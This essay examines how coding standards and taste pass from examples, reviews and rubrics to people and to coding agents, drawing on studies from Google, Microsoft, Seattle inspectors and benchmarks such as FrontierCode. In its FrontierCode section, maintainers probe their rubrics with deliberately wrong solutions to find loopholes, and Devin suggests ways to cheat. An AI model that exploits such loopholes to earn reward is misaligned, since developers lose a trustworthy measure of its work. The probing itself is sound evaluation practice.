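An accepted example is most useful if it differs a lot from earlier ones, and a rejected example is most useful if it was nearly good enough. In 1970, Patrick Winston, an AI researcher at MIT, used such "near misses" in a program that learned what an arch is from descriptions of toy blocks. After it was given a non-arch whose two pillars touched, the program learned that the pillars of an arch must stand apart.

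A project's history may contain few near misses, because regular contributors stop sending patches that they expect the maintainer to reject. A review comment can also show which feature was at fault faster than near misses can. A contributor who reads "Please split this up, because different people test each module" learns that the problem was changing several modules at once, and that she could probably change two together if the same person tests both.

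### Goodman's emeralds and Kuhn's swans

The count above assumed a list of ten features, but real code has no such list. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how serious this problem is in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), using an invented word, "grue". Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. If that date is still to come, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The observations therefore fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which predict different colors for emeralds first examined after that date.

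Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed just because its definition mentions a date, since people who had grown up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need to mention a date to define "green". The maintainer's decisions raise the same difficulty, because they all fit the rule "one module until the end of the year, and two after that". Contrasting examples can eliminate any particular rival rule, but somebody can always construct another that agrees with every decision so far.

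Goodman's solution was that people extend the words they have successfully extended before. "Green" has a long record of use in predictions that "grue" lacks. On this view, examples convey a standard only to learners who already have suitable habits of generalising.

Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, described how a community gives its members such habits. His account works as a reply to Goodman's puzzle, though he was not writing about it. In the 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, he observed that physics students often say they have understood a chapter perfectly but can't solve the problems at the end. They know that force equals mass times acceleration, but the equation takes different forms for a falling stone and a pendulum, and the law alone doesn't tell them how to get from one to the other. They learn by working through solved problems until a new problem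 looks like one they have met before.

In a later essay, *Second Thoughts on Paradigms*, Kuhn imagined a boy walking through a zoo with his father. The father points out a swan. The boy calls the next bird a swan too, and his father tells him it is a goose. After more attempts and corrections, the boy sorts swans, geese and ducks as his father does, although neither has defined any of them. Strange rules could also fit the same examples, but people with the same training don't think of them.

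Kuhn's account explains how a group of programmers can agree about new code after seeing only a limited number of examples. It also means that an outsider who reads the same examples may generalise differently. A group can also agree on a similarity that doesn't matter, so the account doesn't guarantee that the shared standard is good.

### Readability certification at Google

*Knowledge Sharing*, a chapter from Google's book on software engineering, describes how the company turned this sort of training into a formal programme. In Google's early days, employee Craig Silverstein sat down with every new hire and went through their first major change line by line. He commented on everything from spacing to the shared tools the newcomer could have used. When Google began hiring too fast for one person to keep up, volunteers took over.

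Google calls the programme "readability", and engineers earn a separate certificate for each programming language. Nearly every change needs approval from someone certified in its language, though a certified author can give this approval themselves. To earn the certificate, an engineer sends changes to a central group of reviewers from across the company, who comment on idiom, structure, documentation and tests. The reviewers make fewer comments as the engineer absorbs the standard, and eventually they grant the certificate. About 20 per cent of Google's engineers are taking part at any given time, and 1 to 2 per cent are readability reviewers.

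Reviewers use written rules throughout code review. In 2019 Google's C++ style guide was 40 pages long, and the company's other advice on good practice was many times longer, which is more than a newcomer can absorb. When a reviewer sees a problem, they cite the relevant guideline, and the author can read the reasons behind it. Much of the reviewer's skill is knowing which guideline fits the code, which is close to what Kant meant by judgment.

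Modern Descartes' *Readability* (2023) is a former reviewer's account of the programme from both sides. The author reviewed about 100,000 lines of Python written by hundreds of people. At first each change took well over an hour, at roughly one line a minute. Several months later the author was ten times faster, and could sometimes infer a programmer's career from the code. One comment told a programmer who had learned from examples of good Java, "You seem to come from a Java background", and recommended a shorter Python equivalent for a Java pattern.

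The essay also describes what can go wrong. Early on, the author submitted a small improvement to an old research file, and the assigned reviewer criticised the entire file. The author thinks this review cost Google about $5,000 in lost time. Some reviewers behaved like human linters, and others had a vendetta against a particular language feature. The author advises other companies to copy the mentoring but not the rule that blocks uncertified changes.

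Google's researchers found that changes by certified engineers get through review significantly faster, even after controlling for their tenure at Google and the extra approval that uncertified engineers need. Most engineers who finished the certification programme thought it worthwhile. But review speed doesn't measure code quality, and Google acknowledges that it relied on engineers' satisfaction because it lacked a more objective measure.

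### What happens in ordinary reviews

Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, analysed about 9 million changes that programmers made at Google between January 2014 and July 2016. They also interviewed the early employee who had introduced code review there. The employee's main purpose was to force programmers to write code that others could understand, rather than to catch bugs, because later programmers would learn from that code.

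People who had joined Google within the past year typically received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues. The researchers think reviewers need to ask fewer questions as authors get to know the code, and that what authors learn from review may pay off over time. Comments could also decline if people who disliked Google's standards left early, or if reviewers hesitated to correct senior colleagues.

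Most changes received no comment apart from the approval. Like the contributor who studied patches A, B and C, the author of such a change learns that it was acceptable but not which of its features made it so.

When reviewers do write something, they often write about taste. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, sorted 570 comments from 200 discussions at Microsoft. These are some of their categories:

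| Subject of the comment | Comments | Share of all 570 |
|---|---|---|
| Better coding practices | 58 | 10% |
| Unnecessary or unused code | 55 | 10% |
| Readability | 52 | 9% |
| Defects | 78 | 14% |
| Where to read more about an issue | 12 | 2% |

The top three rows are improvements to code that may already work. Together they outnumber comments about defects by about two to one, and a third of them concern minimality. Yet when the researchers surveyed 873 programmers, 44 per cent said their main reason for reviewing code was to find defects, and 39 per cent said it was to improve the code.

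Bacchelli and Bird sampled only discussions with at least two comments, so they left out suggestions that the code's author accepted without replying. The number of comments on a subject is also a poor guide to its importance. Several interviewees complained that reviewers pick on formatting because it is easy. One senior developer had often seen reviewers comment on formatting and miss a security problem in the same change. A newcomer who inferred the team's priorities from the number of comments would overrate trivial matters.

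In the survey, 82 per cent of respondents said that reviewers who already know the changed files give different feedback, and many described it as deeper and focused more on ideas than on naming or style. A newcomer whose reviewers don't know the code may therefore learn its conventions but little about its abstractions.

### Food inspectors in Seattle

These studies observed what programmers were already doing, so they can't show whether review brings people's judgments closer together. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a randomised trial that tested this among food inspectors in Seattle and King County. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, ran the trial with Becky Elias, who managed the inspectors.

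Ho and Elias randomly assigned half the inspectors to peer review. For 16 weeks, each inspector in this group spent one day a week visiting restaurants with a randomly chosen colleague. The two took turns conducting inspections, scored each one independently, and then compared scores. The other inspectors worked alone as before.

Paired inspectors saw the same kitchen and applied the same health code, but they disagreed nearly 60 per cent of the time. The federal model code runs to almost 800 pages, as Ho notes in an article about the trial, but some of its terms still need interpretation. Health codes require "adequate spacing" between foods, for example. Two Seattle inspectors also disagreed about whether the same Caesar dressing, made with raw eggs, was a violation.

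Ho and Elias (2019) explain in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* that the 60 per cent is the share of inspections in which the pair cited major items differently, not the share of items they disagreed about. If a form had 45 items and two inspectors agreed on each one 98 per cent of the time, they would still differ on at least one item in about 60 per cent of inspections, because 1 − 0.98⁴⁵ ≈ 0.6. Inspectors can therefore reach different results in many cases while agreeing closely about most of the rules.

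Ho then compared the two groups on more than 28,000 inspections that inspectors had carried out alone. Peer review led inspectors to detect 17 to 19 per cent more violations. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had rarely cited violations before, so the inspectors also became more consistent with one another, though substantial differences remained.

Ray Solis, who had been an inspector for 18 years, used to ask deli managers whether they could take their meat slicer apart. A year earlier, a slicer that looked spotless but was dirty inside had contributed to a salmonella outbreak. Three colleagues reported picking up his habits after working with him. Some of what they learned, such as the slicer question, was easy to put into words, but they learned it by watching him work.

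The trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from examples and how much from rules, because the inspectors in the peer-review group also met every week to clarify the health code, and the department wrote standards for the violations that caused the most disagreement. The trial does suggest that having two people judge the same case independently, and seeing where they differ, is an easy way to find out which rules are worth writing.

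Maintainers could copy this by reviewing some pull requests in pairs, each writing comments before reading the other's. They might gain less than the inspectors did, because many programmers can already read their colleagues' reviews, while the inspectors usually worked alone. Improvement would also be harder to measure. Finding more violations is probably a good sign in food inspection, because a dirty slicer is dangerous whoever looks at it, but more comments on a pull request might only mean that reviewers had become fussier. Comparing reviews also wouldn't expose a bad habit that the whole team shared.

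### Two programs that learned from examples

Researchers tried to learn standards of code from examples well before today's language models. In 2008 Raymond Buse and Westley Weimer of the University of Virginia had 120 students rate the readability of 100 short pieces of Java from 1 to 5, which gave them 12,000 ratings. They used a program to measure simple features of each piece, such as line length, blank lines and the number of names per line, and a statistical model to find which features went with high ratings.

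Buse and Weimer's model predicted whether people would find a piece of code more or less readable, and it was right about 80 per cent of the time. It also matched the average rating better than a typical student did. This was an early sign that a program could predict a judgment of taste without anyone stating the standard, although Buse and Weimer had chosen the features it used.

Those features were superficial and, like the complexity metrics, did not capture what a name means. In 2011 Daryl Posnett and two colleagues matched or beat the model with three measures of size and complexity, so the model may mostly have learned that people find short, simple pieces of code easier to read.

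In 2014, Miltiadis Allamanis and three colleagues presented Naturalize, a system that learned coding conventions from a project's own code and needed no ratings. They found that about a third of code reviews contained feedback about such conventions. Naturalize estimates how likely each word or symbol is, given the ones just before it. Suppose a project's loops begin `for (int i` 95 times and `for (int idx` 5 times. After `for (int`, `i` is then 19 times as likely as `idx`, so the system might suggest `i` to a programmer who had written `idx`. This example uses only one occurrence of the name, while the real system considers all of them.

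The system's top suggestions for names were 94 per cent accurate. The researchers used it to produce 18 patches for five open-source projects, which accepted 14 of them. The sample is small, and maintainers may accept a harmless renaming they saw no need for. Still, the system learned conventions from code alone, and the people who worked on that code mostly agreed with its suggestions.

Naturalize treats whatever is common as the standard, so it can't distinguish a convention from a widespread bad habit. It does try to leave an unusual name alone when the programmer may have chosen it because the code does something unusual. Both systems dealt mainly with the surface of code, and neither could have determined whether the warehouse and the accountant should share a function.

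### Accidents, fashion and deference

People who learn from examples can pick up anything that happens to accompany good work. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, trained models on real decisions, such as which pull requests maintainers merged. They chose real decisions partly because people also learn their field's norms by watching what others accept and reward. They then had to test for misleading cues, such as the time of day someone posted a text, which may help predict its reception but has nothing to do with its quality.

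A newcomer who studies merged pull requests has the same problem but no statistical tests to help her. She may notice that pull requests with long descriptions are merged quickly, and start writing long descriptions herself. But perhaps the longest-serving contributors write those descriptions, and the maintainer merges their work quickly because he trusts them.

Conventions also persist in code after they stop being useful. A team that changes a convention can revise a sentence in its guide in a minute, but hundreds of functions in the old style may stay in the repository for years. A newcomer can't tell from reading them that the team would no longer write them that way.

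Deference is harder to detect. In interviews with Sadowski and colleagues, people at Google described reviewers who dragged out a review or withheld approval to make an author change their behaviour. *The Standard of Code Review* (george24601, 2019), a set of notes on code review research, lists what developers mentioned in connection with reviews that had met pushback: code style 46 times, the tone of the feedback 43 times and readability reviews 34 times. An author who needs approval has a reason to comply even when a comment is unconvincing. A year later, an author who agrees with the standard and one who has merely given in may both receive fewer comments.

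A written rule is easier to challenge than a standard that exists only in a senior colleague's verdicts. If the shop's guide said "always raise an error when a record is missing", the newcomer could point to discount codes and ask for an exception. If she has only his verdicts, she can point out that he accepted a `return None` last month, but he can reply that last month's case was different. Without a stated reason, she has no good way to show that the two cases are alike. Google's practice of citing guidelines in review helps because it gives the code's author a stated reason to dispute.

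### When agents do the practice

Review can correct a learner only if the learner has written something. Osmani (2026), in *Earning taste and judgment*, argues that this writing practice is disappearing. He says taste "used to be a byproduct of the reps" and attributes nearly all of his own to thousands of repetitions of routine work, such as fixing bugs and writing standard code. Coding agents, AI systems that write and test code with little supervision, now do much of that work.

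He borrows an example from Scott Hanselman of Microsoft. Two parts of a program run at the same time, and the result is wrong if they finish in the wrong order. An agent tries to fix this by inserting `sleep()`, which makes one part wait briefly. The fault then appears less often but remains. A senior developer would notice this and could explain it to a junior colleague. A junior developer who skips the review puts the fault into the live system, where it later crashes the site.

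Osmani also cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that junior and standard technology jobs have fallen by 34 per cent since early 2020, compared with 19 per cent for senior and managerial ones. This suggests that fewer people are getting the training, though he thinks part of the fall is a correction for earlier overhiring. The figures don't measure how much the remaining juniors learn, and he offers no measurement of taste.

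His argument applies to some ways of learning more than others. Agents produce plenty of code to read, and a junior developer can ask one for two versions of a function to compare. But correction of the developer's own attempts is harder to replace. If a reviewer objects to a `return None` that an agent wrote, the comment is about a choice the junior developer may never have considered.

Osmani advises juniors to read far more code than they generate and to build a few things by hand. He also suggests writing one sentence about every mistake an agent makes and looking for patterns after thirty days. Another exercise is to write a set of criteria, apply them to fifty real pull requests by agents, and note the surprises. These practices would give a junior developer the contrasts and reasons that bare examples lack.

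However, she has to notice the mistakes first. Osmani himself cites a study by Shaw and Nave in which 1,372 people accepted incorrect AI output nearly 80 per cent of the time. Reviewing can itself be practice. The former readability reviewer became ten times faster by reviewing other people's code, but already knew Python well enough to mentor others. A junior developer would probably learn more by reviewing an agent's work alongside a senior colleague, with each writing down a verdict before they compare, as the inspectors did in Seattle.

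## Turning past judgments into written criteria

Most established projects have a record of their experts' judgments in review comments and decisions to merge or reject changes. Someone can work backward from that record to write criteria that would have produced the same judgments. The result may look like an ordinary style guide, but it can include things the experts would never have thought to write down.

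### Asking the senior engineers

*Encoding Team Standards* (Garg, 2026) recommends interviewing a team's senior engineers and turning their answers into instructions for AI coding tools. Garg, a principal engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, had repeatedly seen two developers get very different code from the same tool in the same codebase. The senior developer would tell the tool where to put a new service and which error handling to reuse, and would warn it against premature abstraction, while the junior developer would just ask for a notification service.

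His interview questions are mostly about what the engineers do in practice. Which conventions do they correct most often in generated code? What makes them reject a change immediately? What separates a clean refactoring from an over-engineered one? A frequent correction becomes a convention for the tool to check, and a reason for rejection becomes a critical check. The team also sorts its standards by importance, which supplies some of the weight that a bare maxim lacks. For the online shop whose reviewer replaced `return None` with an error, part of the result might be:

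```text
Must follow
- If a record has to exist (an invoice, an order), raise an error when it is missing.
Should follow
- Start the name of a function that fetches one record with "load_".
Nice to have
- Put the check for a missing record directly after the fetch.
```

The team keeps this file in the repository with its code. A developer who finds a gap in it proposes a change in a pull request, which colleagues review like any other.

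On one of Garg's projects, the interviews showed that two senior engineers had different thresholds for calling a security problem "critical". Neither had noticed, because they reviewed different pull requests. The Seattle food inspectors hadn't noticed their differences either until they visited restaurants in pairs. After the team wrote a shared instruction, a less experienced developer used it in a review and immediately caught a missing authorization check. This is one anecdote, and the developer would probably have caught the same fault with a generic security checklist.

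An interview can only collect what experts remember and can express. Garg thinks they can express a lot, since a senior engineer who rejects a change on instinct can usually explain why if asked. But some answers will be maxims, such as "Avoid premature abstraction," one of his own examples of what a senior engineer tells the tool. The tool must still determine which abstractions are premature. He also warns that overly prescriptive instructions raise false alarms in unusual cases, and that somebody has to keep instructions up to date. He thinks teams of fifteen almost certainly need written instructions, while teams of five may not.

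### Letting a model explain the experts

Experts' work may show things that they leave out in an interview. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested this in maths tutoring. They used a collection of 700 conversations between tutors and primary-school pupils, each ending with a pupil's mistake. In one, the tutor asks for 6 times 9 plus 2, and the pupil answers 99. The collection includes a novice tutor's reply and an expert teacher's reply to each mistake.

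The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, examples of these conversations and asked it to write down the steps by which the experts decided what to say. They compared its guidance with three steps that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing expert tutors. In the first study, GPT-4o itself replied to pupils' mistakes using each set of guidance. In the second, people with no experience of tutoring maths did so, in five groups:

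| Guidance | People |
|---|---|
| None | 99 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 87 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations | 85 |
| Three steps GPT-4o wrote after reading conversations | 94 |
| Any number of steps GPT-4o wrote after reading conversations | 91 |

In both studies, guidance that GPT-4o drew from the conversations led to better replies than the experts' own account did. It also narrowed the gap in scores between novices and experts.

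GPT-4o both wrote the guidance and scored the replies. As a check, eight experienced tutors rated 40 replies and agreed well with one another about overall quality. Cho and colleagues found similar results with models from other companies. Another difficulty is that two of the three scores, for caring and for sounding human, are about manner. The model's guidance was particularly good at capturing how the experts communicated, which an expert may not think to mention when asked how she makes decisions. The researchers also found that guidance worked better when the model could choose its format, so the limit of three steps may have made the experts' version less effective.

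Cho and colleagues say their findings support Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell. The experts apparently knew things they had not told their interviewers. But a model then put some of those things into words, so the findings also count against the view that nobody could state them.

The study covers only tutoring, but code review produces similar material. GPT-4o received a novice's reply and an expert's reply to the same mistake. A project's history likewise contains an author's first attempt and the version the maintainer merged.

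### Learning a rubric from review comments

A project's history also contains the comments that led from one version to the other. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, present a method for turning such comments into a rubric, developed at the Japanese company Sakana AI. It needs a collection of documents with reviewers' comments attached to particular passages, and works in a loop:

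1. A language model reads the comments and writes a first rubric.
2. A model receives a document, the rubric and a passage that a reviewer commented on. It predicts the comment and lists the criteria it used.
3. A model compares the prediction with the real comment. It gives a score from 0 to 10 for raising the same concern at the same level of detail, and explains the score.
4. A model uses these results to revise the rubric, and the loop returns to step 2.

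Suppose the shop's first rubric contains the criterion "ask for an error when a record is missing". The model reaches the `return None` in `find_coupon`, which looks up discount codes, and predicts the comment "Raise an error here". But the reviewer wrote, "Please tell the customer that the code isn't valid." The prediction scores low, and the model can trace it to the criterion. It might then split the criterion into one for records that must exist and one for codes that customers type in.

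Each criterion has at least four parts. The first of the two might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| When it applies | A function fetches a record that must exist if the shop's data is sound |
| What to say | Ask for an error, and explain that returning `None` makes the program fail later, where the cause is harder to trace |
| Boundary | Leave out values that a customer types, which have their own criterion |
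| Examples | `return None` in `load_invoice`, with the reviewer's comment |

Such a rubric is much closer to one of Daston's thick rules than to a maxim. Because it includes an exemplar, a good result for it does not show that rules work better than examples.

Yoshida and colleagues tried the method on nine tasks, all involving prose rather than code. They used 60 per cent of the documents to learn the rubric, 20 per cent to choose between versions of it and 20 per cent for the final test. In two tasks, on research proposals and essays, people had written the comments during ordinary reviewing. Such collections are scarce, so for the other seven tasks they had a language model write documents and comments based on existing written criteria. The last column of the table averages those seven tasks.

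| What the model received | All nine tasks | Research proposals | Essays | Seven constructed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 2.90 | 3.00 | 7.98 | 2.16 |
| Three similar past comments | 3.97 | 3.05 | 8.39 | 3.48 |
| First rubric | 4.66 | 3.21 | 8.54 | 4.31 |
| Refined rubric | 4.93 | 3.42 | 8.71 | 4.60 |

The refined rubric raised the overall average from 2.90 to 4.93 and beat showing the model three similar comments. Most of the gain came from the first rubric, and predicting and revising added only 0.27 points.

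Nearly all of the improvement was on the constructed tasks, where the comments came from a written standard, so the method was recovering criteria someone had already written down. On research proposals, the refined rubric added 0.42 points, but scores varied by roughly that much between runs. On essays, it added 0.73 points, and the model had already scored almost 8 without help. These results are weak evidence that the method can extract a standard no one has stated. They also don't measure the articulability gap, because the comparison did not include a model trained directly on past comments.

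The method also gives the model the passages the reviewer commented on, so the model never has to pick out which passages deserve a comment. Making that choice is a large part of taste in code review. For example, the shop's reviewer accepted a `return None` in a throwaway script, and a rubric learned only from comments doesn't include what he accepted.

### More than forty hours on one task

A rubric is easier to write for a single change than for a whole project, where it has to cover code nobody has written yet. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, paid for single-change rubrics on a large scale for a benchmark called FrontierCode. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on 36 open-source repositories. Each task took a maintainer over 40 hours, so the whole set took at least 6,000 hours, or about three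 years of full-time work for one person.

A coding agent receives a short description of the change and the project's guidelines on testing and style. It then edits the code, and FrontierCode scores the edits against a rubric. The criteria use several kinds of check:

| Question | Check |
|---|---|
| Does the change work? | Run hidden tests. If many designs are possible, a language model first adapts the tests to the names the agent chose |
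| Are the agent's own tests useful? | Run them on the original code, where they must fail |
| Does the change stay within its scope? | Limit which files the agent may edit and how many lines it may change. A language model may also check where in a file the edits fall |
| Is the code well written? | A language model compares the edits with a criterion in plain words |

The scope check comes closer to testing minimality than any other method so far, because maintainers who knew each task very well set its limits.

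Each criterion is either a blocker, which the maintainer would insist on before merging, or a non-blocker, which affects only the score. Suppose a rubric has blockers worth 4 and 3 points and non-blockers worth 2 and 1. A solution that misses only the two-point criterion scores 8 out of 10, but one that misses only the three-point blocker scores zero.

The maintainers then tested their own rubrics. Each maintainer played a lazy or dishonest programmer and tried to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution. If it passed, the rubric had a loophole, which would matter even more to a developer using the rubric as a reward in training. Devin suggested further ways to cheat. The maintainer also wrote a valid solution that differed from the reference solution, to check that the rubric wasn't so strict that it failed correct work. Finally, the maintainer wrote four solutions meant to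 earn different scores between 0 and 100 per cent, to check that the rubric could rank them.

These attempts provide contrasting cases that a project's ordinary history often lacks. For example, a maintainer can write a large but acceptable patch and see right away whether the rubric wrongly rejects it for its size.

### One warning, written two ways

A task from jsonschema, a C++ project, shows how specific the criteria can be. The program printed warnings in many places. The agent had to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix `warning:` and sends the message to standard error, a channel for messages about problems. It then had to use this function for every warning in the codebase.

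Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer's rubric requires the first of these versions, while Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, consistently wrote the second:

```cpp
// accepted
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes all identifiers.\n"
              << "Other files may refer to them.\n"
              << "You cannot undo it.\n";

// rejected
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes all identifiers.\n";
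std::cerr << "Other files may refer to them.\n";
std::cerr << "You cannot undo it.\n";
```

`<<` sends text to a destination, and `std::cerr` is C++'s name for standard error. `LOG_WARNING()` currently writes to standard error too, so both versions print the same three lines and no test of the output can distinguish them.

Lu and colleagues explain that the rejected version assumes the two destinations will always be the same. If the maintainer later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a log file, the accepted version would put the whole warning in the file. The rejected version would put only the first line there and keep printing the other two on the screen, and somebody would have to find and fix every such warning by hand.

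The requirement is a blocker, so the rejected version scores zero. An agent could argue that it did what the description asked, because only the first line of each message begins with `warning:`. The reply is that the three lines are one message. But another maintainer might have merged the change and left a comment, so the criterion's weight is as much a matter of taste as its content.

### FrontierCode's scores

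When Cognition launched the benchmark in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8 per cent on all 150 tasks, 34.3 per cent on the hardest 100 and 13.4 per cent on the hardest 50. On those 50, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7 per cent. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October, with larger changes and 43 per cent more blocking criteria. These are some of the scores from October:

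| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

Cognition sells Devin and trains coding models, so it has a commercial interest in what counts as good code and in persuading customers that agents still need work. Its own model drops from third to sixth of the eight models in the new version, which is some reassurance that it did not design the test to favour its own model. But it keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which also prevents outsiders from inspecting the criteria. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, takes the figures on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page from Cognition's leaderboard, so the page is not an independent check.

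Cognition says the rubrics measure whether a maintainer would merge a change. But in 80 per cent of version 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the project's actual pull request, partly because closer review kept finding subtle faults in the originals. Someone who spends 40 hours on a change will notice things that an ordinary review misses. The rubrics therefore record a more careful judgment than most merges receive, and an agent could fail with code that the project would normally have accepted.

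### Explaining a verdict and predicting one

The reason for rejecting the split warning fits in one sentence, and a programmer who had read it would get the next multi-line warning right. A general rule that would have led to the verdict in advance is much harder to find.

The rule "Send every line of a warning through `LOG_WARNING()`" is clear but useless outside this task. "Don't treat two things as the same if one may change without the other" applies much more widely, and also explains why the sales tax and the timeout should not share a function. But this broader rule doesn't help a reader notice that `LOG_WARNING()` and `std::cerr` might change independently, or decide whether the fault is serious enough to block a merge.

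Naur's compiler group had the same experience. Its documentation didn't prevent mistakes that its members could easily correct once they saw them. An attempt shows the expert one of the countless things that could go wrong, so the expert only has to explain that mistake.

Collecting many task-specific criteria can lead to broader ones. When Cognition sorted its criteria, it found a group it calls "thoroughness", which includes fixing every instance of a bug when the prompt mentions only one. That rule is useful for any project. An agent that follows it will search for related code, but it still has to recognise the bug when it appears in a different form.

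### Criteria written before any attempt

If people could only write good criteria after seeing attempts, a rubric written beforehand should do badly. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues at Faros AI, 2026) partly tests this. The team wanted to score patches for projects where tests are hard to run.

In their method, an agent reads a description of the task and explores the repository as it was before the change. It then writes a list of yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 3. It sees no candidate patches, and all it learns about the reference patch is its length, L, in changed lines. This sets the approximate number of criteria:

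N = min(60, round(8 + L/12))

For the median reference patch of 7 lines, that gives 9. Under the instructions, the agent may write only criteria that any correct solution could meet. A second model, without access to the repository, then reads each patch and marks which criteria the patch satisfies. The score is the total weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

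The researchers scored 7,291 patches written by fifteen AI systems for 500 Python tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark that uses tests to decide whether a patch solves its task. On 400 of the tasks, some patches passed and others failed. If one of each is picked at random for the same task, the passing patch has the higher rubric score about 83 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The figure was 84 per cent on tasks that the researchers had not used to tune the agent's instructions.

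They also ranked the fifteen systems by the average score of their failing patches. This ranking almost matched the ranking by number of tasks solved, with a correlation of 0.968, where 1 is a perfect match. Even when their patches failed, systems that solved more tasks tended to meet more of the criteria.

A model can therefore predict much of what a correct patch has to do. Writing a rubric cost about 25 cents, far less than 40 hours of a maintainer's time. But Gerek and colleagues checked the scores against tests, not maintainers' verdicts. Both versions of the jsonschema warning would pass the same tests, so such a check could not show whether a model had predicted the objection to the second one in its rubric.

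The group of criteria closest to minimality covers unrelated edits, unnecessary new dependencies and similar damage. Used alone, it ranked the passing patch first only 58 per cent of the time. A low figure is expected, because a patch can be small and tidy without fixing the bug, but it means the high overall figure reflects correctness much more than taste.

The rubrics also depend on chance. When the agent wrote a new rubric for the same task, a patch's score changed by about 0.11 on average. Scores varied much less when the second model judged the same patch again with the same rubric. The reference patches, which the projects had accepted, averaged only 0.81 on the rubrics for their tasks, and about 9 per cent of them scored below 0.5. Some may have had real faults, but the agent may also have demanded things the task didn't require, or the judging model may have made mistakes. In one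 case, four patches made the same one-line change, but three scored 0.76 and the other scored 0.24.

A rubric can fail to predict a verdict because of a problem with the tests. One task was to fix a crash in the web framework Django that occurred when a user entered a year outside the allowed range. Thirteen of the fifteen systems used Django's existing response to malformed dates, and nine of those patches met every criterion in the rubric. All fifteen patches failed because the tests required the exact text "0-0-0", which the task description never mentioned. The rubric could have predicted this only if its writer had guessed an arbitrary choice made in the reference patch.

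A better test for questions of taste would use FrontierCode's maintainers. Each could write criteria from the task description alone, put them aside, and write a second set after seeing several attempts. A colleague who had read neither set could then decide which new attempts to merge. If the first set predicted those decisions nearly as well as the second, maintainers would have little need to see attempts before writing down their standards.

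## Specifying taste for a coding agent

A developer can give a coding agent a project's standard as text to read each time it works, or can train the underlying model to meet the standard without reading it. Suppose the maintainers of an online shop's code dislike needless helper functions. A helper is a small function that does part of another function's work. They ask an agent to make the checkout refuse an empty basket, and it might write either of these:

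```python
# version A
def is_empty(items):
    return len(items) == 0

def checkout(basket):
    if is_empty(basket.items):
        raise EmptyBasket()
    charge(basket)

# version B
def checkout(basket):
    if not basket.items:
        raise EmptyBasket()
    charge(basket)
```

Both versions pass the same tests. The maintainers prefer B because a reader of A has to look up the helper `is_empty` to learn something that B shows directly. They still want to keep the helper that joins an order's details with commas and handles names that contain commas, such as "Smith, Jones & Co".

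The easiest way to convey this is a written instruction, such as "Don't add a helper that the code uses only once, unless it hides a difficult step." The maintainers could also paste A and B into the prompt and label them "rejected" and "accepted". Either method takes a few minutes and works with an agent they have bought from someone else.

The other two routes require training. A developer could write a rubric with a criterion about helpers and reward the agent for patches that score well. Or people could pick the patch they prefer from each of many pairs like A and B, and the developer could train a reward model on their choices, then use its scores to train the agent.

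### What developers write in context files

Written instructions usually go in a context file, a text file in the repository that a coding agent reads before it starts work. Common names are AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, collected 2,303 of these files from 1,925 open-source repositories. They labelled the contents of a sample of 332 by hand:

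| Subject | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% |
| Implementation details, including code style | 70.8% |
| Architecture | 68.1% |
| Maintenance, including readability | 44.6% |
| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |

Many developers are therefore already trying to write down part of their taste. The labels don't separate maxims from checkable rules, though, and one file can contain both. For example, a file the researchers quote requires simple, explicit code, which takes judgment to recognise, and capital letters in constant names, which a linter could enforce.

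Context files tend to grow. Of 100 edits the researchers examined, 66 added instructions and at most 19 removed any. If the shop's maintainers change their minds about helpers, the old instruction may stay in the file.

### Whether context files help

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, February 2026) tested the effect of these context files. It used 138 tasks built from 12 Python repositories whose developers had added such files. Four agents attempted each task with no context file, with a model-generated one, and with the developers' own.

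The developers' files improved the agents' success rate by 2.4 per cent on average. The gain was not statistically significant, because a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five if the files had no effect. The generated files lowered the success rate by 2 per cent, which was not significant either. Both kinds of file raised the cost of running the agents, the generated files by 23 per cent and the developers' files by up to 19 per cent.

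The files affected what the agents did. Agents used uv, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when none did. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more of the repository, which helps explain the extra cost.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026) reported a smaller experiment with 288 runs on 17 tasks from three Python repositories. The agents received no context, the whole context file, or a set of topic files they could consult when they chose.

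| Agent | No context | Whole file | Topic files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

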